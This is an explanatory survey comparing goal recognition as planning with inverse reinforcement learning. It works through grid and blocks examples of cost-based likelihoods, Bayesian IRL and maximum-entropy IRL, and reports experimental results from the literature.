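# Goal recognition as planning compared with inverse reinforcement learning

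## The two problems and the terms they share

Goal recognition as planning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are two artificial intelligence methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Both assume that an agent mostly chooses actions that serve its purpose. Goal recognition picks a goal from a predefined list, while IRL produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action according to how much the agent values it. The observed agent is the *actor*, and the system that infers the actor's goal is the *recognizer*.

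Meneguzzi and Pereira, in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, divide a goal recognition problem into four parts: a description of the environment and its actions, the actor's starting state, a set of *candidate goals*, and a sequence of observations of what the actor did. The recognizer has to find the candidate that the actor is pursuing. Researchers differ slightly on what counts as an answer. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) requires a ranking or a probability for each candidate, while Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, accept the subset of goals that the observations don't rule out. Most researchers assume that the true goal is among the candidates. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) makes this part of the definition by requiring the candidates to be exhaustive and mutually exclusive. A list that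 meets this requirement is a *closed set*.

In IRL, the observer has a model of the environment without its reward function and a set of *demonstrations*, which are recordings of the states an actor visited and the actions it took there, but no list of goals. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward function that best explains the behavior. Its running example is a car merging onto a congested freeway, where recordings of earlier merges can show how much a typical driver cares about speed and about safety. In an early, well-known application, researchers recovered a helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features of flight and used the resulting reward function to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced maneuvers. IRL is often used to copy a skill in this way, but the survey also lists applications that only predict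 behavior, such as which route a taxi will take. *GRAIL* (2026), which uses IRL as a component inside a goal recognizer, distinguishes the two problems by their output, which is a goal label in goal recognition and a reward function in IRL.

### Domain models, plans and observations

The *domain model* describes the environment's possible states, the available actions, and each action's effects and cost. The most common format in goal recognition is STRIPS, a planning language that represents a state as the set of facts that are true in it. Each STRIPS action has preconditions, which must hold before the actor can take it, and lists of the facts it adds and deletes. A goal is also a set of facts, and the actor has reached it once all of them hold.

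Suppose an actor starts at (0,0) on a grid without walls. The first coordinate counts cells east and the second counts cells north. The actor can move one cell east, west, north or south, and each move costs 1. The three candidate destinations are A at (4,0), B at (0,4) and C at (4,4).

```
4   B  .  .  .  C
3   .  .  .  .  .
2   .  .  .  .  .
1   .  .  .  .  .
0   S  .  .  .  A
    0  1  2  3  4      S = start
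```

In STRIPS terms, the first move east has the precondition at(0,0), adds at(1,0) and deletes at(0,0). Destination A is the goal at(4,0).

A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no other plan for the same goal has a lower cost. The only optimal plan for A is four moves east, and the only one for B is four moves north, each with a cost of 4. C has 70 optimal plans, each with a cost of 8, one for every possible order of four moves east and four moves north.

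The recognizer rarely observes the whole plan. Its input is the *observation sequence*, which may consist of actions or states. Ramírez and Geffner count a plan as matching the observed actions if it contains them in the same order, with any number of other actions in between. Formally, there must be a strictly increasing function f from positions in the observation sequence to positions in the plan, such that the j-th observation is action number f(j) in the plan. In their example, the action sequence a, b, c, d, e, a matches the observations b, d, a and a, c, a, but not b, d, c, because c comes before d in the plan.

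This definition allows for missing observations but not noisy ones. Meneguzzi and Pereira call an observation missing when an action leaves no trace in the sequence, and noisy when it leaves the wrong trace, such as a different action from the one the actor took. They also distinguish recognition problems by what the actor knows. Most research assumes the "keyhole" setting, in which the actor is unaware of the recognizer and so neither helps nor hinders it. An actor that knows about the recognizer and objects to being observed may behave misleadingly, and they warn that many of the best algorithms are vulnerable to this.

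Demonstrations in IRL are usually more complete than the observations in goal recognition. Arora and Doshi's basic definition assumes that the observer sees every state and action perfectly, and treats incomplete perception as an extension of the problem. A goal recognizer often has to infer the goal partway through a single run.

### Rewards and policies

A STRIPS action always has exactly the effects the model lists. To model actions with uncertain outcomes, researchers in both fields use a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a *reward function* R, and usually a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. R may assign rewards to states, state-action pairs, or whole transitions.

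A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. It takes over the job of a plan, because under uncertainty the actor needs to know what to do wherever it ends up. The *Q-function* of a policy measures how good a single action is, given what follows:

Q(s, a) = expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

where s₀ = s, a₀ = a, and the actor picks all later actions by the policy π. A rational actor follows a policy that makes the expected sum as large as possible from every state. The Q-function of such a policy is the optimal Q-function, and acting optimally just means taking an action with the highest optimal Q-value wherever one happens to be.

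Planning researchers often prefer costs to rewards. In a *goal MDP*, every action has a positive cost until the actor reaches a goal state, after which all costs are zero. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the Q-function becomes an expected cost that the actor wants to keep small. Goal MDPs are more general than discounted-reward MDPs, even though they don't allow positive rewards along the way. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, cite a result from control theory that one can turn any discounted-reward MDP into an equivalent goal MDP, but the reverse conversion is not possible in general.

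### Bayes' rule over hypotheses

Both methods can treat inference as a matter of probability. The recognizer starts with a *prior* P(G), how probable each goal G was before anyone saw the actor move. It also needs a *likelihood* P(O | G), the probability of the observations O if G is the goal. Bayes' rule combines them into a *posterior*:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) P(G′)

The denominator sums over every candidate G′, so the posteriors add up to 1 across the list, whether or not the true goal is on it.

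Ramírez and Geffner give the example of a man searching three drawers. He may want one item, a second item, or both, with priors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first item is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise in drawer 2. The second item is in drawer 1 with probability only 0.1. The man sometimes overlooks an item in front of him. After an observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again, the posteriors are 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. The first two goals had equal priors, so their posteriors differ only because of the likelihoods. The observed behavior is about 1.7 times as probable if he wants only the first item as it is if he wants only the second.

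The same rule works when the hypotheses are reward functions. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over the space of reward functions. That space is infinite, which makes the computation much harder than a sum over three destinations. Goal recognizers mostly avoid this difficulty because, as *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes, Bayesian methods based on planning typically consider a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones.

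### Boltzmann rationality

Likelihoods require some assumption about how well the actor acts. If the recognizer assumes a flawless actor, one wasted step is enough to rule out the true goal. If it assumes nothing at all, it can rule out nothing, since an actor on an open grid can walk in circles for as long as it likes and still end up anywhere. *Boltzmann rationality* is the usual compromise, and *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) describes it as the most common choice rule in models of noisy human behavior. Better actions are exponentially more likely:

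P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all actions b available in state s. The parameter β is zero or positive and fixes how close to optimal the actor is. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely. As β grows without limit, the actor always takes a best action. Suppose that an actor has two actions and that their Q-values differ by 2. It picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 0.5, 88% at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 3.

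Only the differences between Q-values matter here, because a constant added to all of them cancels. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the actor's behavior unchanged. With costs in place of rewards, the exponent needs a minus sign. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* defines Q as an expected cost but omits the minus sign from the formula, which taken literally would make the highest-cost action the most likely. The surrounding text makes it clear that Ramírez and Geffner meant the opposite.

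The Q-function in the formula can also be defined in different ways. One version assumes that the actor judges each action as if it would behave optimally afterwards. The simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) instead replaced the maximum in the value calculation with an average weighted towards the better actions, so that the actor's estimates allow for its own later mistakes. The two versions converge as β grows.

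*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the exponential model to Luce's work on choice in 1959 and to Ziebart's on IRL in 2010. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports two theoretical justifications for the exponential form. First, among all distributions that match certain constraints taken from the observed behavior, it has the maximum entropy, meaning it assumes the least. Second, it describes an actor that must spend energy to find out which option is best. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds some practical support, since researchers have used the model to explain how people place bets and which advertisements they look at.

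The Boltzmann formula is not a good description of people in general. A Boltzmann actor's chance of making a mistake depends only on how much worse that action is than the best one, whereas people also have systematic biases. *Human irrationality* includes simulated people who are short-sighted, who are too optimistic about outcomes, or who fear losses more than they value gains, and each of these biases needs a different change to the model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that the formula does not model learning either, so modeling an actor who improves with practice takes something more. The formula also doubles the odds of an action if that action is split into two with different names and identical effects, although nothing about the actor has changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that inferring human values accurately will take richer models.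 The formula is still used mostly because it is simple, has a single parameter, and never assigns a probability of exactly zero to a clumsy but possible action.

### Where the two lines of work came from

Goal recognition grew out of plan recognition, which tries to identify the actor's whole plan as well as its goal. From the 1980s onwards, researchers mostly matched behavior against a *plan library*, a stored collection of ways to pursue each goal. Ramírez and Geffner list matching methods ranging from logical deduction in 1986 to later ones that parsed actions like the words of a sentence or ran inference in Bayesian networks. People mostly wrote the libraries by hand, so an actor who pursued a goal in a way the writer had not thought of would match nothing. Meneguzzi and Pereira date the first practical recognizer that used a planning-style domain model to 1995, but libraries remained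 the norm.

In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner's *Plan Recognition as Planning* replaced the library with a planner, a program that computes plans from a domain model and can generate the relevant ones when the recognizer needs them. Anyone with a domain model and a list of possible goals could then use existing planning software for recognition. The 2009 version accepted a goal only if some optimal plan for it matched the observations. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* dropped that requirement and derived probabilities from differences in plan cost. Planners can also use what the libraries contained. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, which Ramírez and Geffner wrote in 2009 and published in 2016, shows how to translate libraries into STRIPS, including libraries that refer back to themselves.

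IRL came from control theory and machine learning. Control theorists had long studied *inverse optimal control*, which the lecture notes *An Invitation to Imitation* treat as the older name for IRL, the search for a cost function under which planned behavior mimics an expert's. Arora and Doshi instead use the term for methods that learn the expert's policy directly. Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) followed with the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that covers IRL alongside a parallel line of work in economics, they wanted both to model how humans and animals learn and to obtain a reward function for building a capable agent. Ng and Russell also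 noted in their abstract that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal, a difficulty the field has faced ever since.

The two lines of research developed mostly apart, but they share at least one source in cognitive science. Baker and colleagues inferred people's goals from their movements by modeling each person as a planner in an MDP. Ramírez and Geffner took the assumption of "soft rationality" from that work, and Arora and Doshi cite it in connection with Russell's original hope of modeling human behavior.

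## Goal recognition as planning: choosing among given goals under a known model

Ramírez and Geffner write a recognition problem as a triple ⟨P, 𝒢, O⟩, where P combines the domain model and the initial state, 𝒢 is the finite set of candidate goals, and O is the observation sequence. On the grid from the previous section, P contains 25 possible facts, one for each cell the actor might be in, and 80 actions, one for each move between neighboring cells. The candidates are again A at (4,0), B at (0,4) and C at (4,4). Suppose O consists of two moves east, from (0,0) to (1,0) and then to (2,0). The task is to infer which candidate the actor is heading for.

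### The optimal-plan test

The 2009 test keeps a goal if some optimal plan for it matches the observations. Listing every optimal plan is impractical in a large domain, so Ramírez and Geffner turned the observations into extra goals. They gave each observed action a copy that has the same effects and also adds a new fact. Each copy after the first has the previous copy's new fact as a precondition, so a plan can achieve all the new facts only by including the observed actions in order.

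The planner then computes c(G), the lowest cost of any plan for G, and c(G,O), the lowest cost of any plan that reaches G and also collects every receipt. G passes the test exactly when c(G) = c(G,O), meaning that at least one lowest-cost plan for G fits what the recognizer saw. On the grid, A passes because both costs are 4, and C passes because both are 8. B fails because walking to (2,0) and then to (0,4) costs 8, while the direct route costs 4.

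Ramírez and Geffner also give an example in which an actor rearranges six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The cheapest plan for each word takes 14 actions. The recognizer sees only three actions: the actor unstacks T from A, unstacks R from E, and picks up T. Only "tray" has a 14-action plan that includes all three, so the recognizer rules out the other two words.

The test covered 2,447 problems from four planning domains. In the hardest domain, the recognizer had to pick out a word from about 20 candidates. On average, 10.3 words passed the test when a tenth of the actor's actions were visible, and 2.1 passed when half were visible. An optimal planner took 20 minutes or more per problem, while a shortcut that estimates plans without search took less than half a second. The shortcut's answers overlapped with the exact ones by 74% to 94%, measured as the number of goals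 in both answers divided by the number in either.

The test doesn't rank the goals that pass, so the recognizer on the grid can't determine whether A or C is more likely. It also assumes that the actor behaves optimally. If the actor steps east, changes its mind and steps back west, complying with these observations adds 2 to the cost of reaching every destination, so all three fail and the recognizer returns no goal. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina (2019) call the failure to handle "even marginally suboptimal plans" a significant limitation. At the end of their 2009 paper, Ramírez and Geffner had already suggested fixing this by weighting each goal by the extra cost of complying with the observations.

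### From cost differences to probabilities

The 2010 version adds a prior over the candidate goals and replaces the yes-or-no test with a likelihood. Ramírez and Geffner compare c(G,O) with c(G,¬O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does *not* contain the whole observation sequence in order. They assume that the probability of each case falls exponentially with its cost:

P(O | G) = α exp(−β c(G,O))

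P(¬O | G) = α exp(−β c(G,¬O))

This is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole plans instead of single actions. The two probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes α and gives:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β (c(G,O) − c(G,¬O))))

The likelihood is 0.5 if complying with the observations has the same cost as not complying, above 0.5 if complying has a lower cost, and below 0.5 if it has a higher cost. If no plan can reach G without the observed actions, c(G,¬O) is infinite and the likelihood is 1.

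Both costs come from solving ordinary planning problems. This time, each observed action gets an extra effect, a fact recording that the observation has been matched. The action adds this fact only if the fact for the previous observation is already true, so the last fact becomes true only if the plan contains all the observed actions in order. For each candidate goal G, the recognizer calls the planner twice, once to achieve G with the last fact true and once to achieve G with it false. Any planner that supports negative goals can be used without modification.

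For the two moves east, with β = 1 and equal priors, the results are:

| Goal | c(G,O) | c(G,¬O) | Difference | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The only optimal plan for A starts with the two observed moves, so an actor heading for A would have to make a detour to avoid them. An actor heading for C could just as well have started north. A and C both passed the 2009 test, but the observed moves are more likely under A, so A gets the higher posterior.

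The new formula also works for the actor that stepped east and then back west. The cost difference is 2 for all three destinations, so their likelihoods are equal and each posterior stays at one third. That seems right, because a wasted loop gives no evidence about where the actor is going.

Ramírez and Geffner show the same thing on a larger, 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals. The actor takes a winding path that fits no optimal plan for any of the goals, so the 2009 test rejects all six. Under the 2010 formula, other goals are more likely than the true one for the first part of the walk, but the true goal is clearly the most likely after step 11. At step 6, the plan cost of complying with the observations is 3.17 higher than that of not complying for one of the wrong goals and only 0.83 higher for another, so the second ranks higher even though neither fits perfectly.

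### What the formula leaves out

The probability of the observations should be a sum over every plan that contains them. Ramírez and Geffner replace this sum with its largest term, the lowest-cost plan. They acknowledge that if a goal has four plans tied for the lowest cost and only one fits the observations, the formula gives a likelihood of 0.5 instead of the more natural 0.25. They consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the best plans that do and do not fit the observations are unique or differ in cost.

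An open grid is far from meeting that last condition. Only 15 of C's 70 optimal plans start with two moves east. If an actor heading for C picked one of the 70 at random, the likelihood of those two moves would be 15/70, or about 0.21, instead of 0.5. If the other two likelihoods stayed the same, the posterior probability of A would be 0.79 instead of 0.63.

The problem gets worse as the actor keeps going east. After four moves it is standing on A, and only one of C's 70 optimal plans starts that way. But the cost differences for A and C are still −2 and 0, so the posterior of A has only risen to 0.64. Counting C's optimal plans would make it 0.98. A higher β doesn't help much, because C's likelihood is 0.5 for any β, so the posterior of A can't exceed two thirds. If the actor then takes one step north, the cost of complying with the observations increases for A, and the posterior of C rises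 to 0.81.

So an actor that is heading for C and happens to go east first will look for a while as if it were heading for A, even though it has made no mistake. Ramírez and Geffner point this out and defend the result, because A better predicts what the recognizer has seen so far.

### A cheaper version for navigation

If the recognizer has to update its answer after every new observation, it makes two planner calls per goal each time. Meneguzzi and Pereira put the total at 2 × |𝒢| × |O| calls, where |𝒢| is the number of candidate goals and |O| the number of observations, so three goals and eight observations require 48 calls.

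Masters and Sardina show that replacing c(G,¬O) with the plain optimal cost c(G), as in the 2009 paper, gives identical results in all but one case and takes less than half the time. The cheapest plan for G either contains the observations or it doesn't, so c(G) is the smaller of c(G,O) and c(G,¬O). The two formulas can therefore give different results only when complying with the observations is strictly cheaper than not complying, as it is for A on the grid. There the simpler formula gives differences of 0 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C, so A loses its advantage over C.

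For navigation, they go further and drop the history. Every candidate's cost includes the same path so far, so that path can't affect the ranking. The recognizer only needs the cost from the current cell to each goal, minus the cost from the start to that goal. At (2,0) this gives −2 for A, 2 for B and −2 for C, the same order as before. Their motivating example is an observer in an airport who wants to know which gate a passenger is walking to. The passenger may crisscross the terminal to buy a newspaper and a coffee, but an observer who knows the entrance and the passenger's current position can ignore these detours.

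### How well it works

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 version in six domains with equal priors and a cost of 1 for every action. They picked a hidden goal, generated a plan for it, and showed the recognizer 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the plan's actions. The hidden plans were optimal in four domains and suboptimal in the other two, Campus and Kitchen. Each result is an average over 15 problems. They compared an optimal planner with LAMA, a faster planner that doesn't guarantee the lowest-cost plan. They ran LAMA in one mode that kept improving its plans for up to 240 seconds per recognition problem, and in a "greedy" mode that stopped at the first plan it found.

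The results below are for the optimal planner and greedy LAMA with only 10% of the actions visible. "Top" is the share of problems in which the true goal was ranked most likely, alone or in a tie, and "tied" is the average number of goals ranked most likely.

| Domain | Average number of goals | Optimal: top | Optimal: tied | Optimal: seconds | Greedy: top | Greedy: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
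| Block Words | 20 | 100% | 6.0 | 1,184 | 0% | 53 |
| Grid with keys | 7.5 | 75% | 1.4 | 73 | 75% | 4 |
| Intrusion detection | 15 | 100% | 1.8 | 26 | 100% | 4 |
| Logistics | 10 | 90% | 2.3 | 121 | 60% | 4 |
| Campus | 2 | 93% | 1.3 | 1 | 67% | 1 |
| Kitchen | 3 | 88% | 1.3 | 78 | 88% | 2 |

With half or more of the actions visible, the optimal planner always ranked the true goal among the most likely in all six domains. LAMA with its 240-second limit did just as well. Greedy LAMA usually did well, but in Block Words it missed the true goal in about a quarter of the problems even with the complete plan visible. The likelihood depends on the difference between two plan costs, so a planner that overestimates either one can easily rank the goals in the wrong order.

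These are good results, but the setup favors the method. A tie counts as a success, and in Kitchen an average of 1.5 out of three goals were tied for the lead even when every action was visible. In four of the domains the hidden actor was a perfect planner, which is close to what the formula assumes. Meneguzzi and Pereira add that most later researchers reused variations of the 2009 problem set, which came from a planning competition and isn't necessarily representative of real recognition problems.

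In later tests, false observations hurt Ramírez and Geffner's recognizer far more than wasted steps did. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, re-ran it on 12 domains and measured how far its answers overlapped with a reference set of correct ones. The average overlap was 0.77 for optimal actors and 0.74 for suboptimal ones. Adding random false observations, equal to about 20% of each sequence, reduced these figures to 0.35 and 0.34.

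The difference makes sense because the 2010 formula allows for an actor that wastes steps but treats every observation as correct, so c(G,O) includes the cost of actions that never happened. Meneguzzi and colleagues propose an alternative that estimates costs from how often each action must occur, without searching for a full plan, and can ignore a fixed share of the observations. It reached 0.68 and 0.69 on the noisy problems. However, they set the share to 20%, the error rate they had introduced themselves, and a real observer would have to know how unreliable its sensors are to choose this value.

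### What the observer has to know in advance

None of these recognizers needs training data. They need quite a lot of other information instead, and each piece does a different job:

- The actions and their effects allow a planner to generate plans for any candidate goal, including goals that combine several aims.
- The costs separate plausible plans from silly ones. Without them, a walk to B by way of (2,0) would be as good an explanation as any other.
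- The initial state tells the planner where to start. The same two moves would mean something else if the actor had started somewhere else.
- The list of goals turns an open-ended question into a finite one, with two planner calls per goal.

The observer also has to choose a prior and a value for β. Meneguzzi and Pereira found that almost everyone gives every goal the same prior, so in practice the prior has very little effect.

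Mistakes in the costs are easy to overlook and can change the answer. Suppose the bottom row of the grid is muddy, so that every move east along it costs the actor 3 instead of 1. The lowest-cost route to A now goes through the second row and costs 6. Taking the two muddy steps anyway adds 4 to the minimum cost of reaching either A or C, so the two goals tie at just under 0.50 each. A recognizer whose model leaves out the mud will still give A a probability of 0.63. This is too high because the model has the wrong costs, even though its actions, goals and observations are correct.

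The 2010 method also assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that both the actor and the observer know the initial state. In 2011, Ramírez and Geffner relaxed both assumptions by moving from classical planning to decision processes.

### The true goal is on the list by definition

The methods so far also assume a closed set of goals. Meneguzzi and colleagues define a recognition problem as one in which the observations come from a plan for some goal in the candidate set. They say this "bakes into the definition the assumption" that the set contains the right answer. If the actor wants something outside the set, the case doesn't count as a recognition problem under this definition.

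The 2010 version builds in the assumption that the actor's goal is on the list. It gives every other goal a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. As long as at least one listed goal is still possible, the listed goals share all the probability, however badly they explain what the actor did.

The 2009 test handled a missing goal a bit better, since it could return an empty answer. But an empty answer was not a reliable sign that the true goal was missing, because a single wasted step could also produce one. The probabilistic version no longer returns an empty answer in either case, and what a recognizer does when the true goal is missing became a separate research problem.

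More recent methods have changed the model substantially but still choose from a finite list of goals. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) uses hierarchical task networks, in which a goal is a task, such as making soup, and the model lists ways to break each task into smaller ones until only simple actions are left. An earlier recognizer by Höller and colleagues (2018) could only check whether a task was compatible with the observations. To get probabilities, Zhang and colleagues model how a task produces observations in three stages: the actor picks a way to break the task down, puts the resulting actions in a workable order, and carries out part of the sequence while the recognizer watches. They compute the likelihood by comparing the best execution that fits the observations with the best execution overall, which is the same idea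 as the cost difference.

Their definition starts with "a finite set of candidate goals" and a prior over it, and their version of Bayes' rule sums over that set. In their main test domain, where an actor cooks meals of up to three courses, there are more than 1,000 candidates. Two planner calls for each would take too long, so they first find the five goals with the shortest plans that fit the observations and then compute posteriors only for those.

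This narrows the list a second time. When the recognizer had seen the first 20% of the actions, the true meal was among the five in 22% of cases, and the recognizer ranked it first in 10.5%, against 6% for the older method. With 40% of the actions visible, the true meal was among the five 73% of the time, and with 60% it was almost always there. By then the older method named the right meal slightly more often, 81% of the time against 75.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test data, in which the actors always cook in the most efficient way possible, as the older method assumes.

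The new framework is meant to handle actions unrelated to the actor's goal better than the older recognizer does. Zhang and colleagues took a recording of someone making spaghetti carbonara and inserted one extra action, adding milk to a second container. The older recognizer then returned vanilla pudding as an additional goal. When they inserted a stray portion of spaghetti instead, it found no solution. They prove that the new framework would still give carbonara a positive probability, provided a planner can insert unrelated actions into a plan. They didn't have such a planner, so this part of the method is still untested.

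## Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a reward function from demonstrations

Every recognizer in the previous section needs a list of possible goals in advance. IRL searches over reward functions instead. Its input is the demonstrations and an MDP without the reward, which Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* writes as MDP\R. The observer therefore knows the transition probabilities and usually the discount factor γ.

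The grid needs two small changes to become such an MDP. An MDP has no built-in end, so the actor can now stay where it is as well as move. Rewards also lose 10% of their value with each time step (γ = 0.9). The demonstration is a walk of four moves east, from (0,0) to A at (4,0). Here are two reward functions that could explain it:

- The *destination reward* is 1 for every time step the actor spends at A, and 0 everywhere else.
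- The *row penalty* is −1 for every time step the actor spends above the bottom row, and 0 in the bottom row.

### Rewards that make a policy optimal

In 2000, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. They assumed that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the actor's whole policy, and that the policy is optimal. The reward depends only on the state, so it is a list R with one number per state.

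The derivation takes three steps. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities under the actor's policy, and P_a the same table for an actor that takes action a in every state.

1. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so V = R + γ P_π V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γ P_π)⁻¹ R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. The actor collects the current state's reward whichever action it takes. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when its own action leads, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action does: P_π V ≥ P_a V.
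3. Substituting V from the first step gives the condition, which must hold in every state and for every action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γ P_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

On the grid, both reward functions satisfy this condition along the walk. The table shows the value of the next cell for each move the actor could make from (2,0), assuming it acts optimally afterwards.

| Move from (2,0) | Under the destination reward | Under the row penalty |
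|---|---|---|
| East | 9.00 | 0 |
| Stay | 8.10 | 0 |
| West | 7.29 | 0 |
| North | 7.29 | −1 |

Going east is at least as good as any other action in both columns. This would also be true if the reward were zero in every cell, because all actions would then have equal value. For the same reason, the all-zero reward satisfies the condition for every policy in every MDP.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose one of the many reward functions that qualify. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes their two rules of thumb. The first is to make the gap between the best action and the next best as large as possible, while capping the size of the rewards. The second is to keep the rewards small, which pushes most of them to zero. Both are easy to optimize with linear programming, a standard technique for problems with linear constraints.

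The destination reward scores better under both rules here. Its gap at (2,0) is 0.9, while the row penalty leaves east tied with west and staying put. It is also nonzero in only one cell, compared with 20 for the row penalty. But the rules favor a certain kind of explanation, and if the actor simply dislikes leaving the bottom row, the method returns the wrong reward.

Ng and Russell also gave a version for observers who have only recorded trajectories rather than the whole policy. It repeatedly finds a reward under which the demonstrations score higher than every policy generated so far, then adds the best policy for that reward to the set of generated policies. The method has trouble with imperfect demonstrations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that often no single reward function makes an imperfect actor's behavior both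 optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir keep all the reward functions and give each one a probability. They assume that the actor is trying to maximize its total reward and isn't exploring, and that its policy doesn't change over time. They also assume Boltzmann rationality. Each step is then independent evidence, and the likelihood of a demonstration O with steps (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on is a product:

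P(O | R) = Πᵢ [ exp(β Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(sᵢ, b)) ]

Q* is the optimal Q-function for the reward function R, and the sum runs over the actions available in sᵢ. Bayes' rule then gives P(R | O) ∝ P(O | R) P(R). As with Ng and Russell, the observer has to know the transition probabilities to compute Q*. But the actor can make mistakes, and the observer needs to see only some of its actions.

With β = 1, the walk to A has a likelihood of 0.084 under the destination reward, 0.011 under the row penalty and 0.005 under the all-zero reward. If these three rewards were the only possibilities and had equal priors, their posteriors would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.05. The row penalty makes east one of several equally good moves, so an actor with that reward would be unlikely to move east four times consecutively.

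There are infinitely many reward functions, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them with a random walk that moves between similar reward functions and favors those with a higher posterior probability. Computing Q* from scratch at each step would be slow, so the algorithm keeps the current optimal policy and updates it when it stops being optimal. The denominator of the likelihood depends on R, but their paper drops it as if it were a constant. Without it, a reward function that gives the maximum reward in every state would score highest, whatever the actor did.

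The observer can use the prior to express what it already believes about the reward function. When most states don't matter to the actor, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplacian prior, which favors rewards near zero. For planning-like problems, they suggest a prior under which each state's reward is probably either very low or very high, which suits an actor with a few goal states. They also prove that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of their own. If the policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, so its two rules of thumb amount to that prior.

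### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues describe each state s by a list of features f_s, such as a road's speed limit and number of lanes, and assume the reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ · f_s. Adding up the features along a path ζ gives the path's feature counts f_ζ. The learner looks for a probability distribution over paths under which the average feature counts match those of the demonstrations.

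Many distributions do this. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because it has no preference among paths beyond what the features require. When actions have certain outcomes, it has this form, where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1:

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

Paths with equal rewards are therefore equally likely. To find the weights, the learner maximizes the log-likelihood L of the demonstrations by following its gradient:

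∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ = f̃ − Σ_s D_s f_s

Here f̃ is the average feature count in the demonstrations, and D_s is the expected frequency of the actor's visits to state s under the learner's model. The gradient is the observed feature count minus the expected feature count.

Suppose the only feature is the number of cells a path visits above the bottom row, including the start. All walks go from (0,4) to A by one of the 70 shortest routes. The actor demonstrates two of them. The first goes south four times and then east four times, and visits 4 cells above the bottom row. The second goes east twice, south four times and east twice more, and visits 6. The average is 5, and learning might go as follows:

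1. With a weight of 0, all 70 routes are equally likely and the expected count is 7.2. The gradient is 5 − 7.2 = −2.2, so the weight has to go down.
2. With a weight of −1, the expected count falls to 5.8 and the gradient is −0.8.
3. With a weight of −1.57, the expected count is 5. The gradient is zero and learning stops.

The inferred reward is −1.57 for each cell above the bottom row. Listing every path is impossible for larger problems, so the algorithm works backward from the end states to get the probability of each action, then forward from the start to get D_s. When each action has a certain outcome, the log-likelihood has no local maximum lower than the global one, so gradient ascent leads to the best weights.

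Both this method and Bayesian IRL use an exponential formula, but Bayesian IRL applies it to single actions and this method applies it to whole routes. Take an actor at (0,4) that wants to reach A and is close to perfect. If it picks evenly between equally good actions, it goes down the left edge and then along the bottom row with probability 1/16, because that route involves only four choices. A zigzag through the middle involves seven choices and has probability 1/128. Ziebart and colleagues consider this difference a flaw in models that compare actions one at a time. Their model gives each of the 70 equally good routes a probability of 1/70.

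"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests its method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 states, and the learner was given the start and end of each trip. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The best action-based model reached 77.7%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4%. Most of the predictive success therefore comes from assuming that drivers want to arrive quickly, and learning their preferences adds about six percentage points.

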